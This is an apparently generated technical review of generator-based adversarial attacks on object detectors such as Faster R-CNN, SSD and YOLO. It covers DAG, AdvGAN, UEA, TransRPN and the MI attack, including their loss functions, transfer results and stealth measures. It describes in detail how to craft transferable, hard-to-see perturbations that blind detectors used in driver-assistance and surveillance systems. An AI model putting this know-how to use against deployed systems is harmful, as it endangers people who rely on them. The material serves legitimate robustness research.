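# Generative-model attacks on object detectors: stealth, transfer and training cost

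## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and the generators that learn to make them

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and labels it "car", "person" and so on. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and industrial inspection lines depend on object detectors. An adversarial perturbation is a calculated change to the image that makes the detector miss objects, mislabel them or draw boxes where there is nothing. The change may be too faint for a person to notice, or it may be a visible patch. The earliest attacks computed a new perturbation for every image. Since about 2017, researchers have also trained neural networks to produce perturbations, and they later began using image generators that other people had built to make ordinary pictures.

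In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internals of the target model, the detector under attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not, and usually develops the attack on a surrogate model, a detector or classifier whose internals are open to inspection, in the hope that it will also fool the target. Transferability is the extent to which an attack developed on one model also fools another.

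### How a detector works

Nearly all the detectors in this literature begin with a backbone, a network such as VGG16 or ResNet-50 that turns the image into feature maps. A feature map is a grid much coarser than the image, and each cell holds a long list of numbers describing one region of the image. The detectors differ in what follows the backbone.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) divides the remaining work into two stages. In the first, a small region proposal network slides over the feature map and uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each position (three sizes in three shapes). For each anchor, it estimates an objectness score, which is the probability that the box holds an object of any kind, and a correction to the box's position and size. A typical feature map has about 2,400 positions and therefore more than 21,000 anchors. Around 300 of the resulting boxes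 go to the second stage as region proposals. The second stage uses the backbone features inside each proposal to score every class and adjust the box again. Many proposals land on the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

One-stage detectors have no proposal step. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) attaches a fixed set of default boxes to every cell of several feature maps and predicts classes and box corrections directly. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) presents YOLO, which predicts box coordinates and class probabilities in a single pass over the full image. This design made detection faster, with SSD running at 59 frames per second and YOLO at 45, compared with 5 for Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning*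 (2026) still describes Faster R-CNN as a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a transformer detector that works without proposals, anchors or NMS. An encoder lets every position in the feature map draw on every other. A decoder then turns each of a fixed number of learned inputs, called object queries, into either a box with a class label or a "no object" label. During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, so the model learns not to report the same object twice. DETR matched a well-tuned Faster R-CNN overall, with better results on large objects and worse results on small ones.

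SSD and DETR don't generate region proposals, so an attack that corrupts proposals has no target in them. The backbone is the only part that all these detectors have, so several attacks target it.

### Mean average precision, and a fall in it

The usual accuracy score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps a real object's box enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. For each class, the predicted boxes are ranked from most to least confident, and the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) is recorded at each correct box. The average precision is the mean of those values over all real objects of the class, counting zero for each missed object, and mAP is the mean of the average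 precisions over all classes.

Suppose a test set holds four cars and two dogs. The detector's top two car boxes are correct and it misses the other two cars, so the average precision for cars is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Of its four dog boxes, the first and last are correct, so the average precision for dogs is (1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. The mAP is the mean of the two, 0.625. After an attack, the detector finds one car, with its second-ranked box, and no dogs. The average precision falls to 0.5/4 = 0.125 for cars and 0 for dogs, and the mAP falls to 0.0625. This is a drop of 56 percentage points, or 90% of the original mAP.

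A drop in mAP can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the relative figure. When an attack takes a Faster R-CNN from 58.1% to 25.8% mAP, its tables list a drop of 55.59%, although the difference is 32.3 points. Benchmarks also define mAP differently, with some using a single IoU threshold and others averaging over several.

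Success rates are even harder to compare. Nguyen and colleagues left the "fooling rate" out of their own tests because each paper defines a successful attack differently.

### Computing a perturbation for each image: DAG

An optimisation attack searches for a perturbation d that makes the detector fail on x' = x + d, where x is the clean image. It starts from d = 0, computes how to change each pixel to worsen the detector's output, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. A distortion budget, such as a maximum change per pixel, may limit the size of d.

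Detection is a harder target than classification because the attack must spoil many decisions at once. The number of possible boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, dealt with this in Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an attack on Faster R-CNN. For each image DAG draws a random reshuffling of the class labels, so that every proposal t on an object of true class l receives a specific wrong class l'. It then minimises

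L = Σ [ f_l(x', t) − f_l'(x', t) ],

where f is the detector's raw class score and the sum runs over the proposals. Minimising L lowers the score of each right class and raises that of the wrong one. In each round DAG considers only the proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, adds up their gradients, scales the result so that no pixel value moves by more than 0.5 (out of 255) and adds it to the image. It stops when no correct proposal is left, or after 150 rounds.

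The altered image goes through the region proposal network again, which may produce new proposals that the attack never targeted. Xie and colleagues addressed this problem by loosening non-maximum suppression (NMS) during the attack, so that about 3,000 proposals per image survived instead of 300. Nearly every plausible box then lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already disrupted.

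On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard detection dataset, DAG cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone from 69.14% to 5.92%. Xie and colleagues then shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbations, which keeps their size but destroys their pattern. The mAP fell only to 68.68%, so the damage comes from the pattern of the perturbations rather than their size.

DAG is too slow for live video. It needed 41 rounds on average for this detector, each with a backward pass through the network. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, timed it at 9.3 seconds per image, while Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that puts it among methods that take from one minute to more than ten.

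### Training a network to do it: AdvGAN

A perturbation generator shifts computation from the attack to an earlier training stage. The attacker trains a network G once, on many images, and then produces each adversarial image in a single forward pass. Some generators output the finished image, x' = G(x), and others output only the perturbation, so x' = x + G(x).

The model for most later work is AdvGAN, from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. It was not quite the first of its kind: Xiao and colleagues credit Baluja and Fischer, who had independently trained a feed-forward network to produce perturbations in 2017. What AdvGAN added was the machinery of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's output from real images. The training loss has three terms:

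L = L_adv + α L_GAN + β L_hinge.

L_adv rewards fooling the model under attack, L_GAN rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real, and L_hinge penalises any perturbation larger overall than a chosen bound c. The weights α and β set the balance between the three terms. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the attack success rate was 98.3% with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator, so training for realism did not make the attack less effective in this test.

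Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, while a standard optimisation attack took more than three hours. These times exclude training the generator. Training also requires access to the model under attack, or a substitute for it, but the trained generator can run without either. Xiao and colleagues call this a "semi-whitebox" setting.

In their black-box experiments, Xiao and colleagues first trained a copy of the unknown model from its outputs, then trained the generator against the copy. With a fixed copy, the attack succeeded on only 10.3% of attempts against a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When they kept querying the real model with the generator's latest images and updating the copy, the success rate rose to 78.5%. This improvement depended on query access to the target, which is a problem for later generators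 too.

All these experiments concern classifiers, which make one decision per image. Wei and colleagues reused AdvGAN's network in UEA, an attack on object detectors. They trained its generator to damage features, using attention to focus on objects.

### Searching a pretrained image model

A different method uses a GAN or diffusion model trained on ordinary photographs as the generator g, which turns a latent code z into a picture g(z). An attacker can leave the weights of g unchanged and search for a code whose picture, pasted into a scene as an adversarial patch, makes the detector fail. This kind of search produces natural-looking patches from a pretrained GAN.

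The latent-space method is in effect another optimisation attack. DAG searches over pixel changes, AdvGAN's training searches over the weights of G, and the latent-space method searches over z. The attacker doesn't have to train a network but has to repeat the search for each new patch, so the method lacks the speed of AdvGAN's trained generator. The pretrained model restricts the search to images that tend to look like photographs, so a strong patch found among them has some chance of passing for a printed flower or dog. This restriction also excludes patches that might have worked better.

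### Grades of transfer

"Transfers well" can mean several things. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish five, here roughly in order of difficulty:

- cross-image: a perturbation computed for one image goes onto another;
- cross-resolution: the target processes images at a different size;
- cross-training-dataset: the target has the same design but learned from other data;
- cross-backbone: the target has a different feature-extracting network and is otherwise the same;
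- cross-model: the target is a different kind of detector, for instance YOLO where the surrogate was SSD.

They treat only cross-model transfer as evidence that an attack works in the black-box setting. Cross-image transfer is much less meaningful for a trained generator, because the network computes a new perturbation for every image.

DAG's perturbations transferred much less effectively to detectors with a different backbone or architecture. Perturbations built on a Faster R-CNN with the small ZF backbone cut the mAP of the same design, trained on more data, from 61.07% to 22.15%. They lowered the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone only from 69.14% to 66.01%, and that of R-FCN, a different detector with a ResNet-101 backbone, from 78.06% to 75.87%. Adding together perturbations from two surrogates helped somewhat, and one such sum lowered the mAP of R-FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone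 from 76.40% to 63.93%.

A shared backbone does not guarantee that a perturbation will transfer well between detectors. Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer with EBAD, an optimisation attack, on 49 pairs of surrogate and target. Perturbations built on a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 lowered the mAP of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with the same backbone, by 19.05% in relative terms. The drops were only 6.57% for FCOS and 7.37% for DETR, which also use ResNet-50. Random noise with the same maximum change per pixel lowered DETR's mAP by 5.54% in a separate run on more images, so most of DETR's 7.37% drop may not be due to the attack's design. Perturbations built on a mixed group of four surrogates lowered DETR's mAP by 25.47%.

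None of the five attacks in that evaluation uses a trained generator, so it provides limited evidence about generator-based attacks. *Review of adversarial examples for object detection* (2022) includes a smaller test of DAG, UEA and two other attacks against YOLO and SSD, and UEA transferred best.

### Measuring stealth

Papers support the claim that a change is hard to notice with a handful of measures, and these do not measure the same thing.

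| Measure | What it computes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | Square root of the sum of squared pixel changes | Where the change sits; a faint haze and a small bright blot can score alike |
| L-infinity norm | Largest change to any single pixel value | How many pixels change, and whether the pattern shows on a smooth surface such as sky |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | 10 log₁₀(MAX²/MSE) in decibels, with MAX the highest pixel value and MSE the mean squared change; higher means fainter | The same things as the L2 norm, since it rests on the same sum |
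| SSIM (structural similarity) | Product of three comparisons: brightness, contrast and structure; 1 for identical images | Small altered areas, which the average over the image dilutes |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Distance between the features a pretrained network extracts from the two images | Its own weakness: that network is open to adversarial perturbation too |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between the feature statistics of two whole sets of images | Any single image, and whether an altered image still resembles its original |
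| Human ratings | People's judgements of realism or visible difference | Whatever the raters were not asked; results shift with viewing time and wording |

PSNR can be a misleading measure of stealth, as the evaluation by Nguyen and colleagues shows. TOG, which changes no pixel value by more than 10/255, scored 32.13 decibels on Faster R-CNN. DPatch, which puts a plainly visible square into the picture, scored 36.07. DPatch therefore rates as stealthier by PSNR, because it leaves most of the image untouched.

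Human judgement is the more direct test, but what it shows depends on what people are asked. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of images, one clean and one from AdvGAN, for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the AdvGAN image 49.4% of the time, which is about chance. This is good evidence that the images look like normal photographs at a glance, but weaker evidence that nobody could find the change, since the workers weren't asked to look for it.

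Most of the table is irrelevant to adversarial patches, because a patch differs by design from what it covers. Its stealth depends on whether it looks like something that belongs there.

### Three meanings of attention

Much of this work claims to use "attention", and the word covers at least three mechanisms.

One way to focus the attack on objects is to weight the training loss. The attacker scores each part of the image by how likely it is to belong to an object, for instance by adding up the scores of the region proposals that cover it, and multiplies the loss by the resulting map. Training then rewards damage to object regions more than changes elsewhere, which are still allowed.

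A mask is stricter than a loss weighting. The attacker computes x' = x + M∘d, where M is 1 inside the permitted region and 0 outside it, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. This helps stealth by guaranteeing that pixels outside the region stay unchanged, which a loss weighting can only encourage, but it leaves the attack less room.

The attention layers of a transformer are part of the detector. In DETR, they determine how much each position in the feature map draws on the others. An attacker can choose whether to use an object-weighted loss regardless of whether the detector has attention layers. Ren and colleagues used "attention" in another sense, to describe the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN, because it directs the second stage to the places worth classifying.

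## UEA: a generator trained with object attention and feature damage

Wei and colleagues designed Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA) because DAG is slow and transfers poorly to detectors without region proposals. UEA uses a trained generator to make the attack faster. To improve transfer, it also damages the features that the backbone extracts. Faster R-CNN and SSD use image features differently, but both often get them from VGG16, so a perturbation that ruins the VGG16 features should disable both detectors.

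UEA therefore combines a trained generator, an object-weighted loss and feature damage. Much of the later argument about UEA is about which of these produces its results.

### The training loss

The generator G is an encoder-decoder network: it compresses a clean image I into a small internal representation and rebuilds a full-size image G(I) from it. Wei and colleagues trained it and a discriminator D on the 5,011 training images of PASCAL VOC 2007, with a VGG16-based Faster R-CNN as the surrogate model, and got their best generator after six passes through the set. The full loss is

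L = L_GAN + 0.05 L_2 + L_DAG + 0.0001 F_1 + 0.0002 F_2,

where F_1 and F_2 are the same feature loss at two layers of VGG16.

The GAN loss is L_GAN = E[log D(I)] + E[log(1 − D(G(I)))], where E is the average over training images and D gives the probability that an image is clean. Training adjusts D to raise this quantity and G to lower it.

L_2 is the average L2 norm of the change, ‖I − G(I)‖. AdvGAN penalised a perturbation only when it exceeded a chosen bound, while UEA penalises every change but sets no limit. UEA's generator can therefore make a large change if doing so lowers the other loss terms by more than it raises L_2.

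L_DAG is DAG's class loss, which pushes region proposals towards wrong classes. UEA applies it only to proposals that the region proposal network scores at 0.7 or higher. Because the loss acts on Faster R-CNN's final class scores, Wei and colleagues expected it to transfer poorly.

They added the feature loss to fix that. At layer m it is

F_m = ‖ A_m ∘ (X_m − R_m) ‖,

where X_m is the feature map that VGG16 computes from the generated image, R_m is a random feature map that stays fixed throughout training, and A_m is the attention map. Minimising F_m pulls the image's features towards a meaningless pattern. Wei and colleagues note that another target map would also do, as long as it differs from the image's own features.

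The two layers are conv3-3 and conv4-2, the seventh and ninth of VGG16's thirteen convolutional layers. The feature loss still matters despite their small coefficients, because the norm adds up squared differences over every value in a layer's output. For a 300×300 image, conv3-3 produces a 75×75 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 1.44 million values.

### How proposal scores become attention weights

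The attention map comes from the region proposal network. Wei and colleagues take the 300 highest-scoring proposals in an image. For each pixel p, they add up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divide by the total number of proposals N:

a(p) = (1/N) Σ s_n, summed over the proposals that contain p.

They then map these weights onto the coarser grid of each feature layer to get A_m.

Suppose an image has only four proposals. A pixel on a car lies inside two of them, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, so its weight is 1.7/4 = 0.425. A pixel on the road lies inside one proposal with a score of 0.1, so its weight is 0.1/4 = 0.025. A pixel outside all four has a weight of zero.

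The car pixel has 17 times the weight of the road pixel, and training squares that ratio. The feature loss is F = √(Σ a²d²), where a is the weight and d is the difference between a feature value x and its random target. The derivative of F with respect to x is a²d/F, so for the same d, the gradient for features at the car's location is 17² = 289 times as large as for those at the road's.

The weight also depends on how many proposals overlap, so an object with ten overlapping proposals scored 0.5 can get more than five times the weight of an object with a single proposal scored 0.99. The scores measure only whether something looks like an object, so the map doesn't distinguish between classes.

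UEA computes the attention map only during training. At attack time, the generator receives only the clean image, so any concentration on objects must come from its trained weights.

### Results on images and video

Wei and colleagues attacked the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and ran two detectors on the altered images. They trained the generator against Faster R-CNN, the surrogate, so the test on that detector is white-box. They did not use the other detector, SSD300, the version of SSD that takes 300×300 images, in training.

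| Images | Faster R-CNN, mAP (0 to 1) | SSD300, mAP (0 to 1) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
| DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 s |
| UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 s |

DAG and UEA both reduced Faster R-CNN from 70% to 5% mAP, but SSD300 lost 4 percentage points under DAG and 48 under UEA. UEA was about 930 times faster than DAG, not counting the time spent training its generator.

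An ablation suggests that the feature loss is what makes the attack transfer. Wei and colleagues compared generators trained with and without the feature loss for each object class. Without it, the attack still worked well on Faster R-CNN but had a limited effect on SSD300. Adding it made the attack on SSD300 much stronger and left the Faster R-CNN results about the same. They also visualised the conv4 features of the attacked images and found that UEA had visibly disrupted them. They say this disruption leaves the region proposal network with no usable proposals and makes SSD's box predictions wrong or empty.

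In their ablation, Wei and colleagues did not train a generator with the feature loss but without DAG's class loss, so the results don't establish whether UEA needs the class loss. They also did not train one with equal attention weights everywhere, so the ablation doesn't measure the benefit of concentrating on objects rather than damaging features across the whole image.

The video tests used ImageNet VID, a collection of short clips with 30 object classes. Both detectors were trained on it and run on every frame. UEA lowered Faster R-CNN from 43% to 3% mAP and SSD300 from 50% to 6%. SSD300 lost 88% of its original score, compared with 71% on still images.

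UEA treats each frame as a separate image. Faster video detectors fully examine only selected key frames and carry the boxes over to the frames between them. Wei and colleagues argue that an attack on frame-by-frame detection will also defeat those systems, but they did not test any. They list a processing time of 0.3 seconds for video and 0.01 seconds for still images, without explaining the difference. Most of the clips run at 25 or 30 frames per second, which a generator can keep up with if it takes 0.01 seconds per frame but not if it takes 0.3.

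An independent test gave a weaker white-box result. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, ran UEA against their own Faster R-CNN, and its mAP fell from 67.37% to 18.07%. They attribute the shortfall to image size, because UEA's generator always outputs 300×300 images and they had to enlarge these to 600×600 for their detector. When they ran the detector at 300×300, UEA cut its mAP from 65.33% to 3.86%, close to the original result.

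### How visible the changes are

Wei and colleagues describe UEA's changes as imperceptible and say the attention weights contribute to this by limiting the number of perturbed pixels. Their evidence is a figure showing clean, DAG and UEA versions of four sample images, on which DAG needed between 1 and 133 rounds. They describe DAG's perturbation as imperceptible on a cat image that took one round and very obvious on a motorbike image that took 81, while the UEA images all look almost the same as the originals. They give no distortion measure and did not test human viewers.

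The attention weights can't limit the number of perturbed pixels in the way this argument requires, because they multiply differences between feature maps, not changes to the image. Each value in VGG16's conv3-3 map depends on a 40×40-pixel square of the input, and each value in conv4-2 on a 76×76 square, about a quarter of the width of a 300-pixel image. Changing the background next to a car can therefore alter the car's features. Further from any object, the feature loss doesn't reward changing pixels, but the generator rebuilds the entire image and UEA doesn't mask its output, so small differences are likely everywhere.

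Chow and colleagues measured the distortion of four attacks on the same Faster R-CNN. The attacks included their own method, TOG, and RAP, an optimisation attack that corrupts the objectness scores and box positions of region proposals.

| Attack | mAP after attack (clean: 67.37%) | Time, including detection | Largest pixel change (full range = 1) | Share of pixels changed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
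| UEA | 18.07% | 0.17 s | 0.343 | 95.9% | 0.652 |
| TOG | 2.64% | 1.68 s | 0.031 | 97.6% | 0.862 |
| RAP | 4.78% | 4.04 s | 0.082 | 53.1% | 0.994 |
| DAG | 3.56% | 7.99 s | 0.024 | 49.3% | 0.999 |

UEA changed nearly every pixel, while DAG, which has no attention map, changed about half. UEA's largest pixel change was 0.343, or about 87 on a 0 to 255 scale, 14 times DAG's. Its SSIM was by far the lowest of the four. In Wei and colleagues' sample images, however, UEA looked cleaner than DAG.

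Some of this distortion may come from the resizing. If Chow and colleagues compared the images after enlarging UEA's output to 600×600, the lost detail alone would have changed many pixels and lowered the SSIM. Their table does not separate this effect from the attack's. It is still much better evidence than four pictures, and it does not support the claim that attention makes UEA's changes hard to see.

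UEA also gives the attacker no direct control over the amount of distortion. To get a fainter perturbation, the attacker has to raise the weight on L_2, retrain the generator and check the result. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) lists UEA and DAG as lacking "distortion awareness" and proposes an attack in which the amount of added distortion can be controlled.

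### Transfer to other backbones and image sizes

The SSD300 in the original test used VGG16, like the surrogate, so the test measured transfer between detector designs but not between backbones. Wei and colleagues argue that UEA should in theory work against a large class of detectors because most detectors use a feature network. That doesn't follow from their result, since another detector's feature network may compute quite different features.

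Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, make this objection in a stronger form. They call UEA inapplicable to detectors with other backbones, and add that a generator with 300×300 output can't attack a detector that takes 512×512 images. Chow and colleagues had already published measurements that bear on both points. They built attacks on Faster R-CNN with VGG16 and tried them on four other detectors, with these mAP scores:

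| Target model (backbone) | Clean | UEA | DAG | RAP | TOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 (VGG16) | 76.11% | 47.08% | 75.15% | 75.77% | 75.80% |
| SSD512 (VGG16) | 79.83% | 47.66% | 78.38% | 76.84% | 78.09% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 83.43% | 51.92% | 81.21% | 81.80% | 79.47% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 71.84% | 31.88% | 70.37% | 69.45% | 68.60% |

UEA transferred to all four detectors, including two without VGG16 and one that takes 512×512 images. None of the other attacks lowered any detector's score by more than 4 percentage points. Li and colleagues are right that Wei and colleagues had not tested backbones other than VGG16, but wrong that UEA fails on them.

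The table also casts doubt on the original explanation for UEA's transfer. If the attack worked mainly by damaging features that the surrogate and target share, the two SSD models should have lost the most accuracy. They lost 38% and 40% of their original mAP, while YOLOv3 lost 38% with Darknet-53 and 56% with MobileNet. The MobileNet version had the lowest clean score of the four and may simply be more fragile, but these results show no advantage from sharing VGG16. TOG's perturbations hardly affected the SSD models, which is further evidence that a common backbone is not enough for transfer.

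UEA's effect on SSD300 was also smaller than in the original paper, where the detector lost 71% of its mAP. Image size is a less obvious explanation here, since UEA produces images at exactly SSD300's input size. Chow and colleagues used a different SSD300 with a higher clean score, and such differences between trained models can strongly affect results.

They attribute UEA's better transfer to its high distortion. This is plausible, because a large enough change will confuse any detector, whatever its backbone. But they tested each attack at its own level of distortion, so their data can't separate the effect of the perturbations' size from the effect of their pattern. Shuffling UEA's perturbations, as Xie and colleagues did with DAG's, would show how much of the transfer comes from distortion alone.

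Attacks can transfer without high distortion, as TOG did with a different surrogate. Chow and colleagues built TOG's perturbations on SSD512 with a maximum change of 0.031, and these lowered Faster R-CNN from 67.37% to 35.98% and YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 from 83.43% to 56.21%. The YOLOv3 result is close to UEA's 51.92%, with less than a tenth of the maximum pixel change. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, with TOG's perturbations built on Faster R-CNN lowering SSD512 by less than two points.

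*Review of adversarial examples for object detection* also ranks UEA first for transfer. Its target detectors included a YOLO model with a Darknet backbone instead of VGG16.

The fixed image size does limit UEA, but less than Li and colleagues suggest. When Chow and colleagues tested UEA on Faster R-CNN, it left an mAP of 3.86% at 300×300 and between 11.88% and 18.61% at five larger sizes up to 800×800. DAG's images, built at 600×600, were more sensitive to resizing, leaving an mAP of 46.58% at 500×500 and 62.89% at 300×300. The comparison somewhat favours UEA because its images were only enlarged. Shrinking destroys fine detail in the perturbation, and Chow and colleagues found that it weakened attacks more than enlarging did.

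### Feature damage without a generator: TransRPN

Li and colleagues offered TransRPN as an alternative to UEA. It also damages features, but without a generator or an attention map. It is an optimisation attack that starts from the clean image and alters it over up to 20 rounds. Each round changes pixel values by 1 out of 255 in the direction that makes the features less like those of the clean image, whereas UEA pulls features towards a fixed random target. The attack stops early if a pixel value has changed by 15. The loss is the average cosine similarity between clean and altered features at three layers, such as conv3-3, conv4-3 and conv5-3 of VGG16.

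In UEA's own test setting, TransRPN reduced Faster R-CNN from 70% to 4% mAP and SSD300 from 68% to 26%, compared with UEA's published figures of 5% and 20%. TransRPN came close to UEA's transfer without a GAN or any weighting by object region, and its cap on pixel changes was far below the 87 implied by Chow and colleagues' measurement. This suggests that feature damage accounts for most of UEA's transfer and that neither object attention nor very high distortion is essential, although the comparison is indirect because the two attacks differ in several other ways. TransRPN is also slower than UEA because it has to repeat its search for every image.

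Li and colleagues then tested TransRPN on 1,000 images from MS COCO, a larger and more varied dataset than PASCAL VOC. They built it on region proposal networks with different backbones and included random noise with the same distortion budget, a control that the UEA tests lack. Some of the resulting mAP scores were:

| Target model (backbone) | Clean | Random noise | TransRPN, VGG16 surrogate | TransRPN, ResNet-50 surrogate |
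|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 58% | 55% | 2% | 0% |
| SSD (VGG16) | 41% | 39% | 6% | 21% |
| SSD (ResNet-50) | 42% | 41% | 16% | 31% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 40% | 38% | 5% | 17% |

Noise lowered the detectors' scores by at most three points, so the damage came from the pattern. Against the SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone, the VGG16 surrogate cut the score to 16%, while the ResNet-50 surrogate cut it only to 31%. This suggests that transfer doesn't depend on a shared backbone. Li and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNet, which carry signals past some of its layers, make its gradients less general. If they are right, building UEA on VGG16 may have helped it transfer.

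Their ablation is also relevant to UEA's mix of losses. Using the VGG16 surrogate, they compared the feature loss with a confidence loss, which lowers the objectness scores of correct proposals. Against the VGG16-based SSD, the confidence loss alone lowered mAP to 34%, the feature loss alone to 6%, and the two together to 14%. The results for YOLOv3 were similar, at 34%, 5% and 15%. Li and colleagues explain that a loss on the final output overfits to the surrogate, and that adding it to the feature loss diverts part of the gradient from the more transferable goal.

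UEA combines its feature loss with a class loss, L_DAG, which also acts on the surrogate's output and may therefore be reducing UEA's transfer. The result may not carry over to UEA, however, because UEA trains a network instead of searching for each image, and DAG's class loss differs from a loss on objectness scores. Training UEA without L_DAG would show whether the class loss reduces transfer.

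When built on VGG16, TransRPN kept every tested detector below 25% mAP even after heavy JPEG compression. It also transferred to instance segmentation, in which a model outlines each object instead of drawing a box. Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model derived from Faster R-CNN, fell from 54% to 2%, and YOLACT, a one-stage model, fell from 49% to 7%.

### Matching backbones and newer detectors

Nguyen and colleagues didn't run UEA, so their finding that a shared backbone doesn't guarantee strong transfer is based only on EBAD. They also write that UEA needs more than 30 queries to the target. This conflicts with their survey's own summary table, which classifies UEA as a one-shot attack, and with how a trained generator works.

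Averages of the published figures show how much a matching backbone helps. Three ResNet-50 surrogates cut the mAP of RetinaNet, which also uses ResNet-50, by an average of 13.6% in relative terms, compared with 8.6% for three surrogates with other backbones. The averages were 11.0% and 8.9% for Faster R-CNN, and 7.8% and 7.9% for DETR, where a matching backbone made almost no difference.

This is weaker evidence about UEA than it may seem, because EBAD attacks a detector's outputs, whereas the argument for a shared backbone concerns attacks that damage features. TransRPN is the closer comparison because it attacks features, and there too SSD was not especially vulnerable when it had a matching ResNet-50 backbone.

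Nguyen and colleagues also found that white-box results are a poor predictor of transfer. YOLOv3 with a MobileNet backbone lost 43.38% of its mAP when EBAD attacked it directly, the most of the seven detectors tested. Perturbations built on the other six reduced its mAP by only 4.41% on average, the smallest drop of the seven. UEA's original experiment used only two detectors, too few to reveal such a pattern.

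Using four varied surrogates instead of two increased the drop against a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 15.14% to 23.29%. UEA trains on a single Faster R-CNN, but an attacker could add feature terms for other backbones to its loss.

The detectors in the UEA tests date from 2018 or earlier, and newer ones have proved harder to attack by transfer. An attack using the same four surrogates lowered the performance of the larger version of Grounding DINO, a detector pretrained on paired images and text, by only 6.06%, while random noise alone lowered it by 2.45%. Replacing the older surrogates with a pair that included GLIP, another detector pretrained on images and text, reduced the drop to 4.90%.

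Small objects were the exception. The four-surrogate attack cut Grounding DINO's mAP by 14.19% for objects covering less than 32×32 pixels and by 3.46% for large objects. The corresponding drops for the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN were 33.04% and 20.94%. Object size also matters for UEA's attention map, because a pixel's weight depends on how many proposals cover it, and more proposals can cover a large object. Wei and colleagues broke their results down by object class but not by size.

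## The MI attack and key-region limits: making a generator's changes harder to see

Wei and three colleagues described UEA's images as always imperceptible. Three years later, Wei and two of those colleagues, Liang and Cao, were more critical of this kind of attack. They wrote in *Generate More Imperceptible Adversarial Examples for Object Detection* (2021) that existing attacks destroy image features excessively, which makes perturbations visible without improving black-box success. Their "more imperceptible" (MI) attack limits this destruction. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) instead restricted the part of the image that a generator can change, in *Improving the Imperceptibility of Adversarial Examples Based on Weakly Perceptual Perturbation*.

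### Why UEA's training overshoots

UEA's feature loss, ‖A∘(X − R)‖, pulls an image's features X towards a fixed random pattern R. A detector may fail before the features reach R, but the loss has no cutoff and keeps falling until they do.

The pull toward R also doesn't weaken as the features approach it. The gradient of a norm ‖v‖ is v/‖v‖, which has length 1 for any nonzero v. If the attention weights A are equal everywhere, features that have covered 90% of the distance to R are pulled as hard as features that haven't moved.

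The class loss that UEA took from DAG can also keep falling after the attack has succeeded. Suppose a box on a car scores 8 for "car" and 3 for "boat", and training lowers the difference between them, which starts at 5. Once the scores are 2 and 9, the detector reports a boat and the difference is −7, but lowering it to −20 would reduce the loss further. DAG avoids this by ignoring proposals that are already misclassified. UEA has no such rule, so only its discriminator and its penalty on the size of the change limit the distortion.

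### The stopping condition and noise cancellation

Liang and colleagues added what their abstract calls a stopping condition of feature destruction. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which proposes a rival attack, describes the mechanism in more detail. By its account, MI modifies UEA's generator. UEA ran the generator a fixed number of times, but MI uses an object detector to check whether the image has become adversarial and stops when it has.

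Because a trained generator needs only one forward pass, the repeated runs presumably happen during training. If a fixed schedule gave each image ten updates and the check stopped them after an average of two, training would be about five times faster. Liang and colleagues report a speed-up of 4 to 6 times, which would make larger training sets more practical. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* reports a drop from 8.4 seconds to 1.8, a factor of 4.7. These are probably training times too, since UEA's published time for producing an image was 0.01 seconds.

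*Focused Adversarial Attacks* also states that the stopping rule ensures minimally perturbed images, which is too strong a claim. Stopping at the first success avoids further damage, but it doesn't search for a smaller perturbation that would also have worked. The generator also uses the same weights for every image, so an update made for one image alters the output for the others. An image that was only just adversarial when its own updates stopped may look different by the end of training.

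The other addition is a noise cancellation mechanism. The abstract doesn't define it, and *Focused Adversarial Attacks* describes it only as a "noise reduction step". The mechanism presumably removes perturbation that contributes little to the attack.

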